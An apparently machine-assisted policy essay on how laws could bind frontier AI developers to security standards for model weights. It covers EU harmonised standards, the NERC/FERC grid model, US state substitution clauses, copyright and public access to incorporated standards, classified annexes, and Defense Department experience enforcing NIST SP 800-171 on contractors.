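Some choices in a weight-security standard would be hard to describe as merely executive. A committee that decides copying out the weights must take at least 60 days, for example, has weighed the risk of theft against slower research. The EU's system of harmonised standards avoids openly delegating that choice, because developers may show compliance by other means and a standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The citation covers a particular edition, so a private committee cannot change the legal effect just by publishing a new one.

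In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because, once cited, the standard formed part of EU law, even though a private organisation had written it. The dispute partly concerned a standard for crushed rock, which a builder had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. If the EU ever cites a standard for Article 55, the Court may therefore have to decide what "exfiltration" means in it.

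The judgment also emphasised the European Commission's control over the process. The Commission has acknowledged to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it must monitor the work in detail and check the final drafts. Seven of its officials are non-voting observers on JTC 21, the committee writing the AI standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's duty on quality management, because the standard's concept of risk differs from the Act's.

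That refusal shows the Commission doesn't approve everything it receives. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal objectives. This could be a serious limit for model weights, because whether the protection works can depend on a technical choice, such as what counts as unusual access.

### How the electricity grid does it

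The usual answer to the delegation objection is to let experts draft the rules and have a public agency adopt them. Congress chose this for the electricity grid in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act relies on the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes grid standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency. A cybersecurity standard usually goes through these steps:

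1. A NERC drafting team, mostly from the industry, writes the text.
2. Utilities, large customers and other groups vote on it. It needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
3. NERC's board, whose members are independent of the industry, adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves it if it is, among other things, just, reasonable and in the public interest. Otherwise FERC returns it.
5. An approved standard binds the companies it covers, with penalties that can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

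FERC must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise and cannot rewrite a standard itself, but it can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject or change an existing one.

NERC's first mandatory cybersecurity standards show why the agency's role matters. They let companies apply "reasonable business judgment" and accept some risks instead of removing them. FERC approved the standards in January 2008 because weak rules were better than none, but ordered NERC to delete both provisions. An AI developer could use similar wording to avoid an expensive limit on outgoing data.

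The grid's record on speed is mixed. In July 2016, FERC ordered a standard on security risks from suppliers, but the companies did not have to comply until October 2020. After gunmen attacked a substation near San Jose in 2013, FERC waited almost a year but then gave NERC only 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the result in November 2014. An industry body can evidently write a standard quickly when the subject is narrow and the agency sets a deadline.

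The industry vote would be an awkward fit for frontier AI. The grid has well over a thousand companies with different interests, while only a handful of companies train the largest AI models. If six developers held all the votes and a standard needed two-thirds, any three could block it. A body setting standards for securing model weights would need to give votes to others who understand the problem, such as chip makers, security researchers and the national laboratories, or have no industry veto.

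The agency should also be able to write an interim rule if the body produces nothing or keeps submitting a weak draft. There is a legal reason, too, for letting the agency do more than approve or return drafts. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write horse racing's safety rules, because the Federal Trade Commission could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded within weeks by letting the Commission change the rules itself. FERC's public-interest review is broader than that check, but an agency that can also amend the text is legally safer.

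### Federal rules as a substitute for state ones

California, New York and Illinois already have clauses that let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may comply with in place of state duties. A developer opts in by declaring that it will follow the document, so the federal standard isn't copied into state law for everyone.

The clauses differ greatly in scope. In AGORA's text of SB 53, section 22757.13(h) to (j), a developer that follows the designated document counts as complying with "this section", which covers incident reporting. The duty to have and follow a framework, which covers weight security, is in section 22757.12 and still applies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is equally narrow. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's text is broader, because the developer is "deemed in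 compliance with this Act", including its duties on frameworks and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's role | May designate a document by regulation | May designate a document by regulation | Must designate at least one on its website |
| What the document must contain | Incident reporting at least roughly as strict as the state's | The same | The same, plus equivalent independent audits |
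| How it must treat catastrophic risk | It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate it | The same | It must be intended to do so in ways equivalent to the state act |
| Duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state gets copies | The whole act |
| If the document stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |

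Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the audit condition is Illinois's own addition. It makes the clause stricter but does not fully protect model weights, because the federal audit has to cover only risk assessments and incident reporting. If a federal rule covered both very well but omitted weight security, a developer that followed it could argue that Illinois could no longer penalise it for breaking its security promises or make an auditor check them. The attorney general could reply that the rule should never have qualified because it did not treat catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. The developer would still have to keep its promises in California and New York, but neither state requires an audit.

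Illinois could close this gap by adding weight security to the list of topics a federal document must cover, or by limiting the substitution to matching duties. A more immediate problem is that its agency must designate at least one document, but there may be none that meets all the conditions, because Congress has passed no frontier AI law.

SP 800-53 would not qualify in any of the three states because its incident-reporting control, IR-6, lets organisations set their own deadline. California allows 15 days, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

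The clauses answer much of the delegation objection because the legislature sets conditions, a state agency applies them and each developer chooses whether to opt in. A designation can still cover a federal rule after the rule changes. If a federal agency weakened a designated rule, a California developer could keep relying on it until the state revoked the designation, and the statute sets no deadline for revocation. The clauses can also make normally voluntary federal guidance binding, because a developer that has declared it will follow designated guidance violates state law if it does not.

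New York is in the best position to go further and adopt security standards edition by edition. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, while California's agency has no comparable power. The department could plausibly require developers to describe in more detail how they secure model weights. A rule that imposed the high baseline would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the act sets no minimum.

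### Who sits on the committees

An agency that adopts standards drafted by outside bodies can still end up with the industry's preferred rules. The concern is greatest if the regulated companies do most of the drafting, so it matters who takes part.

The two available counts of JTC 21's membership seem to contradict each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and brought the complaint to the Ombudsman, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

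Both could be roughly right, because a self-employed consultant who works for technology companies might tick "independent" in a questionnaire, while the campaigners would count the same person as corporate. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom they work for. The Commission says it has no official statistics on members' affiliations, so it has little basis for assuring anyone that the committee is balanced.

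A headcount is only a rough measure of influence, because standards take years of meetings and a large company can pay an employee to attend all of them. The EU gives four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a total of about €4.2 million a year, but this has to cover standards on every subject. Some of the money clearly helps, since the small business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. But the environmental organisation mostly just follows the work.

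The emergency measures of October 2025 may have given more influence to people who can attend often, because the small drafting groups consist of experts who are already active. ETUC reports that some experts raised concerns about the measures and that the committee's chair wrote a plan to take those concerns into account.

This committee works on high-risk AI systems, so its membership is only indirect evidence about who would write rules for frontier model weights. ISO/IEC 27001 raises a different problem because China's national standards body is a member of the committee responsible for it. An American law that followed future editions would therefore give a Chinese state body a vote on rules meant partly to stop Chinese spies. That body has one vote among dozens and could not weaken the standard alone, but a legislature might reasonably prefer not to have to defend its involvement.

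### What developers know and what they want

The main defence of industry's role is that few other people have the expertise. The Commission argues that turning legal duties into technical specifications requires industry knowledge. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is a fair point for model weights, because someone who has never run a large training cluster could easily write a rule that stops researchers from doing their jobs and does little to prevent theft.

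AI developers don't have all the knowledge needed to write security standards. Intelligence agencies, which already work with NIST on SP 800-53, know more about state hackers, and chip makers know more about protecting weights inside an accelerator. Developers are most clearly needed to judge how a control would affect their research and services, which is also where their own interests are strongest.

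Those interests partly match the public's, since no developer wants a competitor to get its best model for free. They diverge because the developer does not bear all the harm from a theft. For illustration, suppose a control costs $50 million and lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, the control is worth only $20 million to it, and it would rationally vote against requiring it. If the stolen model would also do $10 billion of damage to other people, the control is worth $120 million to society as a whole. A developer's experts could therefore describe the costs honestly and still recommend too little security.

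Large developers might also support requirements that are stricter than necessary if these keep out smaller competitors. Requiring a specially built data centre, for example, could favour a company that already has one, even if a cheaper measure would protect model weights equally well. An agency that only checked whether a draft standard was strict enough would miss this problem.

The agency would benefit from having some experts of its own and requiring every participant to disclose their employer and major clients. Disclosure would not exclude developers' staff, so it would avoid the Commission's objection to its stricter rules. For weight security, though, the agency probably shouldn't publish the participants' names, because a list of people who know how each developer protects its weights would help an intelligence service find someone to bribe. The agency could instead publish only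 the number of participants from each company.

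## Public access to standards that become law

People should be able to read the law without paying for it. This is an argument against naming ISO/IEC 27001 in a frontier AI law, because ISO and IEC hold the copyright in the standard and sell it. The argument does not apply to NIST's SP 800-53, which anyone can download for free.

ISO/IEC 27001 is not very expensive on its own. GRC Solutions' *ISO/IEC 27001 2022 Standard*, a reseller's page, lists it at $149. Another reseller's page, en-standard.eu's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, lists it at €142.56 for 19 pages, or about €7.50 a page. But those 19 pages rely on other documents, which ISO also sells:

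- ISO/IEC 27000 defines the terms that ISO/IEC 27001 uses.
- ISO/IEC 27002 explains how to implement the controls in Annex A.
- ISO/IEC 27005 gives guidance on assessing and managing risks.
- ISO/IEC 27006-1 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 set rules for the bodies that issue certificates.

A reader would therefore need at least two documents to know exactly what the law required, and might need all six to judge how far to trust a certificate. ISO sells ISO/IEC 27001 in a bundle with 27000, 27002 and 27005 for 546 Swiss francs, discounted from 607.

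### What "reasonably available" means

US federal law lets agencies incorporate documents that cost money. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), an agency generally cannot penalise someone under a rule that it should have published in the Federal Register but did not. An incorporated document counts as published only if the Register's director approves its incorporation and it is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected thereby".

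The statute does not specify whether a document that costs $149 is reasonably available. In 2012 a group led by the law professor Peter Strauss asked the Office of the Federal Register to require free online access. The office declined in its 2014 rule, partly because agencies might then have to stop using private standards and write their own. Instead, 1 CFR part 51 requires an agency to summarise the document and explain how interested parties can get it. The office also keeps a copy that people can inspect in person, but this is of little use to those who live far away.

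The phrase "class of persons affected" is also ambiguous. If it means only the developers that must comply, ISO/IEC 27001 passes easily. If it includes people a stolen model might harm, it covers nearly everyone, and the price matters more.

The Administrative Conference's non-binding 2011 recommendation on incorporation by reference advises agencies to consider who needs the document, whether those people can afford it, and whether the public needs it to judge how well the agency's programme works. Under the recommendation, agencies should also count the total cost when a document refers to others, as ISO/IEC 27001 does. If the document is copyrighted, the agency should work with the owner to improve access, for example through a free read-only copy.

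Like the edition rule, the federal test does not bind Congress or state legislatures. California has a similar test for its own agencies' regulations, which requires that people be able to get the document from the agency or from a commonly known source. The legislature could name ISO/IEC 27001 in a statute without meeting either test.

### Who may post a copy

If a law requires developers to follow a private standard, someone may post the standard online for free. American courts have disagreed for decades about whether the copyright owner can stop them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains.

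Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns on his website. The towns had adopted a private association's model code, and the association told him to remove the codes. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for Veeck, holding that the codes entered the public domain when they became law. Six judges dissented.

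The court limited its ruling to a model code that its author had promoted for use as legislation, and did not decide what happens when a law refers to a standard written for other purposes. ISO/IEC 27001 is much closer to a standard of that kind, since companies mostly adopt it to reassure customers. Two other appeals courts had already protected the owners of such works. In 1994 the Second Circuit let the publisher of a guide to used car prices keep its copyright, although states used the guide to set minimum insurance payments. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit did the same for the American Medical Association's list of medical procedure codes, which a federal agency had made compulsory. The Second Circuit covers New York and the Ninth covers California, so the owner of a standard would have better precedents in two of the states with frontier AI laws than in Texas.

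In a related case, *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Georgia could not hold copyright in the explanatory notes to its official code. A private company had written the notes for a state commission, and Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, had posted them despite the state's claim to copyright. The Court held that legislators and judges cannot own copyright in what they write as part of their official duties. It treated the notes as the legislature's own work because the commission was an arm of the legislature.

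Campaigners for public access often quote the Court's line that "no one can own the law". But under the Court's test, whether a text can be copyrighted depends on who wrote it, and the Court did not decide whether a privately written standard loses its copyright when a legislature adopts it. The courts that have considered this question since 2020 have held that the ruling does not remove the copyright in such standards.

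Courts have mostly decided recent cases on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court considers the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the harm to the owner's market. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that posting standards non-commercially was fair use, insofar as governments had incorporated them into law. The ruling allowed Public.Resource.Org to keep 184 of the disputed standards online. The court did not decide whether the standards bodies kept their copyrights after incorporation, or whether a business could post the standards.

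### The UpCodes cases

The company UpCodes lets people read building codes for free and charges for extra features such as annotation and AI tools. Several standards bodies have sued it, with mixed results. In 2023 a federal court in Missouri refused to order UpCodes to take down codes for health care buildings. In 2024 a California court found that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) still owned its copyrights and would not rule for UpCodes on fair use without a trial. The NFPA and UpCodes settled in 2025.

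On 7 April 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled on ten steel and aluminium standards written by ASTM, which also wrote the toy safety standard. Philadelphia had adopted a building code that incorporated the ten standards. In *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, Judge Restrepo (2026) concluded for the court that UpCodes would probably succeed in showing fair use, even though it is a business and had copied the standards in full. ASTM publishes the standards as current best practice, while UpCodes publishes them as the law of a particular place.

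The court ruled only on whether to block the copying while the lawsuit continued, so the outcome could still change. It did not decide whether the copyrights were valid, and it said it lacked the evidence to judge the harm to ASTM. Sales of standards bring in about 70% of ASTM's revenue, but nobody had shown how much of that came from standards incorporated into law.

One of the court's reasons was that there was probably less demand for the versions UpCodes posted, because ASTM had already replaced nine of the ten standards with newer editions. That reason would not help someone who posted a standard named in a law with a dynamic reference. If a law always required the current edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the free copy would be of the same edition that ISO was selling.

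The strength of the reference also matters. Suppose a reporter posts the whole of ISO/IEC 27001 after one of these invented events:

- A federal regulation requires frontier developers to comply with the 2022 edition. The reporter has a strong fair use argument, because the entire text now imposes duties.
- A state law requires developers to consider "standards such as ISO/IEC 27001". The argument is weaker. Restrepo noted that the ruling did not cover every standard that a code "merely referenced".
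- A developer promises in its own framework to follow the standard. California's SB 53 then makes the promise enforceable, but no government has adopted the text. The reporter could argue that it has become part of the developer's legal duties, but this goes further than any of the rulings above.

The current frontier AI laws lead to the last of these situations, giving the public a reason to read private standards without giving anyone a clear right to post them.

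### Sales revenue and the Pro Codes Act

Standards bodies answer that their work costs money. Volunteers write much of the text, but someone has to organise the committees, edit the drafts and publish the results. In his testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Pauley of NFPA argued that copyright pays for this work and spares taxpayers the cost. The Mass Law Blog, which follows copyright cases, argues that in 2023 the court in Washington underestimated the economic harm.

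The digital rights group EFF (2026) replies that the volunteers and government employees who develop the codes do not need copyright as an incentive. This is probably true of most of them, but someone would still have to pay the staff. Sponsors, members and governments could all contribute, though each source of funding has its own drawback. For example, a committee that depended on large AI developers for its budget might hesitate to write rules they disliked.

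ISO would have an unusual amount of revenue to lose if a frontier AI law led to a free online copy of ISO/IEC 27001. The law might bind only a handful of developers, but companies worldwide buy the standard for ordinary commercial reasons, and all of them could use the free copy instead.

The Pro Codes Act is a proposed compromise that would let a standard keep its copyright after a government incorporates it, as long as people can read it online for free. A version failed in the House in July 2024 because it fell short of the two-thirds majority required under the procedure used. Senators from both parties introduced the latest Senate version, the *Protecting and Enhancing Public Access to Codes Act of 2026*, on 19 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Pro Codes Act of 2026*, still lists it as introduced.

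According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 House version of the Pro Codes Act would let a standards body require readers to create an account, and the body would not have to let them print or download the text. EFF objects that researchers and journalists would face new barriers. *An Updated Pro Codes Act*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, proposes passing the bill with stronger rights of access.

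Some standards bodies oppose the bill for the opposite reason. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2026) told the House Judiciary Committee in April that the bill would force private organisations to give away their work. ISO could make the same objection, because an American legislature can name its standard without asking ISO. ISO would then have to offer free access or risk losing its American copyright in whatever the law incorporated.

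The bill would not end the lawsuits either. It would confirm that the copyright exists, but defendants could still raise the fair use defence that succeeded in Washington, or make constitutional arguments.

Free read-only access seems a good compromise for weight security standards. An employee or reporter who wants to check a security promise mostly needs to read a few pages, whereas a builder may need to carry a code around a construction site. NFPA already offers its codes this way. The American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO, also hosts read-only copies of some standards that federal regulations incorporate.

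A legislature could make access a condition with an invented clause such as:

- "No standard binds a developer under this act unless anyone can read its full text online free of charge."

This would leave the decision to ISO. If ISO refused, the state could offer to pay it a fee, an option the Congressional Research Service also discusses. Or the legislature could write similar requirements in its own words, since copyright protects the wording of a standard but not the ideas in it. This would take more work, and the state would have to keep the text up to date, but it would be manageable for a 19-page standard.

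### Access in the European Union

In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice dealt more directly with whether an unpublished standard can bind anyone. EU law limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires manufacturers to measure them by ISO methods, which the EU had not published in its Official Journal. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that these methods gave unrealistically low readings. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air, and smokers cover some of them with their fingers and lips, but the testing machine does not.

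The Court upheld the law. It held that the ISO methods could bind manufacturers, which could get the official text through national standards bodies, but not the public in general unless the EU published them. By this reasoning, an EU law could probably require frontier developers to follow ISO/IEC 27001 even if other people had to pay to read it.

*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) was about the right to see a standard. In 2018, Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards that supported EU rules on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024). The Commission refused on copyright grounds. The Court overturned the refusal because harmonised standards form part of EU law, as it had held in *James Elliott*, and there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

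The Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision not to abolish the copyright. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on blocs standards bodies funding* (2024), the two bodies maintain that copyright may still limit what people can do with a standard after the Commission releases it. The applicants' lawyers predicted that national bodies would no longer be able to sell harmonised standards and that Europe would have to rebuild the system.

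After the judgment, the Commission also agreed to release some international standards belonging to ISO and IEC, which sued it in December 2024. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them first, did not separately consider whether the public interest extended to international standards, and ignored the possible effect on international relations. The EU's General Court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

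A Court of Justice ruling in April 2026 probably makes the standards bodies' case harder to argue. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that certain standards built into EU law must be available to the people and organisations the law affects, even if someone owns the intellectual property. The EU is responsible for the cost, and the standards bodies' argument also suggests that the government that chose to use their work should pay.

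The Article 55 duty to protect frontier models does not incorporate any ISO standard, and the EU's code of practice is free to read. But if the Commission cites a harmonised standard for Article 55, the 2024 judgment gives anyone a good basis for requesting a copy.

Access to a finished standard also comes too late for anyone who wanted to change it. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness while committees are still writing the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

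### Who needs the text

The price of ISO/IEC 27001 should not matter to a large frontier developer. ISO's bundle costs around a millionth of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53. Auditors can also afford it and usually own the standards they check against. A small company hoping to train a frontier model would spend far more on chips than on standards, so the usual argument that paid standards burden small businesses is weak here.

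The case for public access is stronger for people outside the companies and for the companies' employees. In the UpCodes case, Restrepo listed people other than the regulated companies who benefit from access to building codes, including residents, officials who enforce the codes, reporters who cover enforcement and people who want to change the law. Most of these have a counterpart in AI. A legislator in another state may want to know whether California's approach is worth copying, and a researcher may want to compare a developer's promises with what the standard requires.

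Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer notices that nobody has read the alerts from the training cluster for a month. The developer has promised in its framework to follow ISO/IEC 27001, and the engineer wonders whether this is a violation worth reporting to the state. The company probably has a copy of the standard, but asking for it might attract attention, and buying one would cost $149. Annex A of the standard includes a control on monitoring, but the engineer would also need to know whether the company had adopted that control for the training cluster. That information is in the company's scope statement and statement of applicability, which ISO does not sell and the company might not share.

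Free access to the standard would therefore solve only part of the engineer's problem. SP 800-53 has a similar gap, since anyone can read its controls but only the company knows how it filled in the blanks. A legislature that cared about public scrutiny could both make ISO/IEC 27001 free and require developers to publish the scope of their certificates and a list of the controls they apply, though the publication requirement would help more.

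### Rules too sensitive to publish

Publishing a security rule can also help attackers. The best guidance against foreign intelligence services may come from agencies that study those services, and some of it is classified, including parts of the US government's TEMPEST standards. These standards deal with spies who reconstruct data from stray signals from electronic equipment. RAND lists eavesdropping among 38 ways to reach model weights, so a law meant to stop the strongest attackers might need such standards.

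Regulators already bind private companies to texts that the public cannot read. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires nuclear plants to defend against a particular kind of attack. Its published rule describes the attackers in general terms, including their training and the possibility of inside help, but the commission keeps the details in restricted documents that it shares with the plants.

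After criminals disrupted the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration sent pipeline companies a detailed cybersecurity directive and withheld it from the public. Companies complained that some of the measures did not suit their equipment. In July 2022 the agency published a replacement that set outcomes and let companies propose how to reach them.

American law seems to allow the government to enforce an unpublished standard against a company that has seen the text. The publication rule in 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1) makes an exception for anyone with "actual and timely notice", and the statute separately exempts properly classified material. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), a traveller challenged a secret TSA policy on showing identification at airports. The Ninth Circuit read the policy in private and rejected his claim that the secrecy violated due process, partly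 because airline staff had told him what he had to do. A court would probably be less willing to accept the secrecy if the government sought criminal penalties.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a different result in *Heinrich* (2009). Airport security in Vienna had removed Gottfried Heinrich from a plane because he was carrying tennis rackets. The EU had not published the annex that listed forbidden items, so Heinrich could not have read it before he packed, and the Court held that the annex could not bind individuals. A developer that receives a restricted standard from a regulator is closer to the cigarette manufacturers in the 2022 case, so EU law would probably treat it differently from Heinrich.

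A legislature can therefore probably bind frontier developers to a text that the public may not read. Whether it should is less clear, because secrecy would cause several practical problems:

- Many AI researchers and engineers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get US security clearances. The people who had to build the protections might not be allowed to read the requirements.
- California's attorney general could not easily enforce a standard that the state's lawyers were not cleared to see, so classified requirements would suit a federal law much better than a state one.
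- A new company could not estimate the cost of complying until the government had decided to show it the text.
- Fewer people would look for mistakes. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random number generator in a NIST standard could contain a back door. They could do this because NIST had published the design. NIST advised against using it in 2013, after leaked documents increased suspicion that the National Security Agency had planted one.

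These are good reasons to keep the restricted part small. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have published most of what a legislature would need to begin with, including measures against state attackers. An invented clause could divide the rest:

- "The Department shall publish the kinds of attacker that a developer must be able to stop and the main protections required. It may put further details in a restricted annex only if publishing them would help an attacker. The annex binds a developer from 90 days after the developer receives it."

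An auditor with a security clearance could then check the annex and publish only whether the developer had complied. The public would have to trust the auditor about the details, but could still see what the developer had to achieve and argue that the requirement was too weak.

Whether a protection belongs in the annex depends on whether it still works when a thief knows about it. A rule that two people must approve any copying still works, as does a limit on outgoing data, but an alarm threshold does not. If a thief knew that the system raised an alert whenever an account read more than 1% of a weight file, the thief could use many accounts and read slightly less than 1% with each.

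## What happened when US defence contractors were bound to a NIST standard

The US Defense Department has required its contractors to follow a NIST security standard for about a decade. Their record is the closest thing to a test of a law requiring AI developers to secure their model weights, because the contractors are also private companies holding information that foreign governments want to steal. According to the Washington Post, Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of material on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network in January and February 2018. That is more than half the size of the 1-terabyte weight file in the earlier examples.

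### The clause and its 110 requirements

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the US Defense Department's purchasing rules, requires contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171 if their systems hold "controlled unclassified information". This is sensitive government information that is not officially secret, such as technical drawings for a weapon. These contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department has put the clause in nearly all its contracts since October 2016, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement the standard.

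NIST derived SP 800-171 from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 by removing the controls that apply only to federal agencies or do little for confidentiality. Revision 2 has 110 requirements, most of them a sentence long, in 14 families. Some leave important values open. For example, computers must lock after a period of inactivity, but the standard does not specify how long.

At first the Department of Defense relied mostly on contractors' own assurances. Under a companion provision in federal regulations (eCFR), by submitting a bid, a company represents that it will implement SP 800-171. If it had not yet met a requirement, it could comply by writing a plan to meet it.

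From 30 November 2020, companies seeking new contracts also had to score their own compliance with the standard. They start with 110 points and deduct one, three or five for each missing requirement, depending on its importance, so the lowest possible score is −203. This rule did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies*, published in 2022, warned that security problems at universities and research companies could therefore go undetected.

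### What the auditors found

The defense secretary asked the inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, to examine whether contractors were protecting controlled information. The resulting report was the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but not at random. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, involved no controlled information or kept that information on government systems. They audited the remaining nine and revisited a tenth from an earlier audit.

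The auditors found basic deficiencies at the nine contractors, including missing multifactor login, weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and access that did not match people's jobs. The audit came out 19 months after the deadline for implementing the standard.

The auditors' sample shows that signing the clause did not guarantee even ordinary security. It does not show how common deficiencies were among such contractors, because the auditors may have chosen companies that were unusual in some way. If nine randomly chosen contractors had all had deficiencies, the auditors could have concluded with 95% confidence that at least 72% of such contractors did.

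The department's own offices had not set up a process to check compliance, and did not always know which contractors held controlled information. They also disagreed about what to require where the standard left details unspecified. The auditors wanted the department to require passwords of at least 15 characters and a screen lock after 15 minutes of inactivity. The chief information officer's staff replied that federal rules prohibited adding such requirements, and the inspector general disagreed.

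The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) combines the 2019 audit with four others published between 2018 and 2023, covering 29 contractors in total. Four of the five audits found contractors without multifactor login or strong passwords, and four found vulnerabilities that contractors had not identified or fixed in time. One of the five, from 2020, concerned AI data and technology but covered only two contractors. The auditors tested requirements they considered especially critical, so their results do not give a compliance rate for all 110 requirements.

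Fixing the problems was also slow. In October 2023, 24 of the auditors' recommendations about contracting officials' oversight were still open, some after four years.

Government assessors also score some contractors, but the department does not publish the results, so outsiders cannot check how far companies' own scores differ from the government's. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports on two recent surveys of contractors by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both firms sell security services to contractors, so their surveys are weaker evidence than the audits.

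### Settlements under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment, plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor that lies about its security can therefore owe far more than it would have spent on the missing controls. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, which gives a company's own security staff a reason to report false claims.

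The Justice Department began a special effort against cybersecurity fraud in October 2021. Several defence contractors have since settled:

| Contractor | Settlement | What the government or whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne (2022) | $9 million | It misrepresented its compliance with security requirements |
| Penn State (2024) | $1.25 million | It lacked required controls and did not carry out its plans to add them |
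| MORSECORP (2025) | $4.6 million | It reported a score of 104 and was slow to correct it after a consultant found −142 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing (2025) | $8.4 million | Raytheon used a noncompliant internal network for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation (2025) | $875,000 | It reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist |

The companies settled before a court decided whether they were liable. MORSECORP's two scores are 246 points apart on a scale that spans 313 points, which suggests how much a self-assessment can differ from an outside assessment. The Georgia Tech case resembles the earlier example of an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that left out the training cluster, because a good score is of little use if it describes the wrong system.

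All five cases in the table began with a whistleblower. They show that insiders can expose false security claims, but not how common such claims are, because a company whose staff kept quiet would not appear. The inspector general's 2023 report describes five contractors that had all failed to find or fix vulnerabilities in time. It does not show how common such failures are either, because the Justice Department was already investigating those contractors for suspected fraud.

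### The 2024 edition freeze

The original clause bound a contractor to the edition of SP 800-171 in force when the department issued the solicitation (its invitation to bid). The reference was therefore dynamic for new contracts but normally static once a company had signed one. Federal regulations usually have to cite a dated edition. The department could use a dynamic reference here, probably because the clause takes effect through a contract that the company chooses to sign.

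This worked while NIST's changes were small. Revision 2, from 2020, left the 110 requirements of the 2016 edition as they were. But Revision 3 was a substantial rewrite, and the clause gave contractors no grace period:

1. On 2 May 2024, with Revision 3 almost ready, the department issued a "class deviation", an order that changes a clause across many contracts. As ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (DFARS 252.204-7012)* explains, contractors now had to comply with Revision 2 instead of the edition in force at the time of solicitation.
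2. On 14 May, NIST published Revision 3.
3. Solicitations issued after that date continued to require Revision 2.

Without the deviation, a company that bid on a new contract on 15 May could have had to meet an edition that was one day old. If it already had contracts under Revision 2, it would have had to apply two different sets of controls to the same network. The department wanted to give industry time for a more orderly transition. It was also writing rules for a certification programme based on Revision 2, so assessors would have tested contractors against an older edition than their newest contracts required.

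The freeze was meant to smooth the transition to Revision 3, but more than two years later the Defense Department, which now also uses the name Department of War, had still not made the change. Its July 2026 memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, again required Revision 2. Contractors therefore still work from a list of requirements that has barely changed since 2016.

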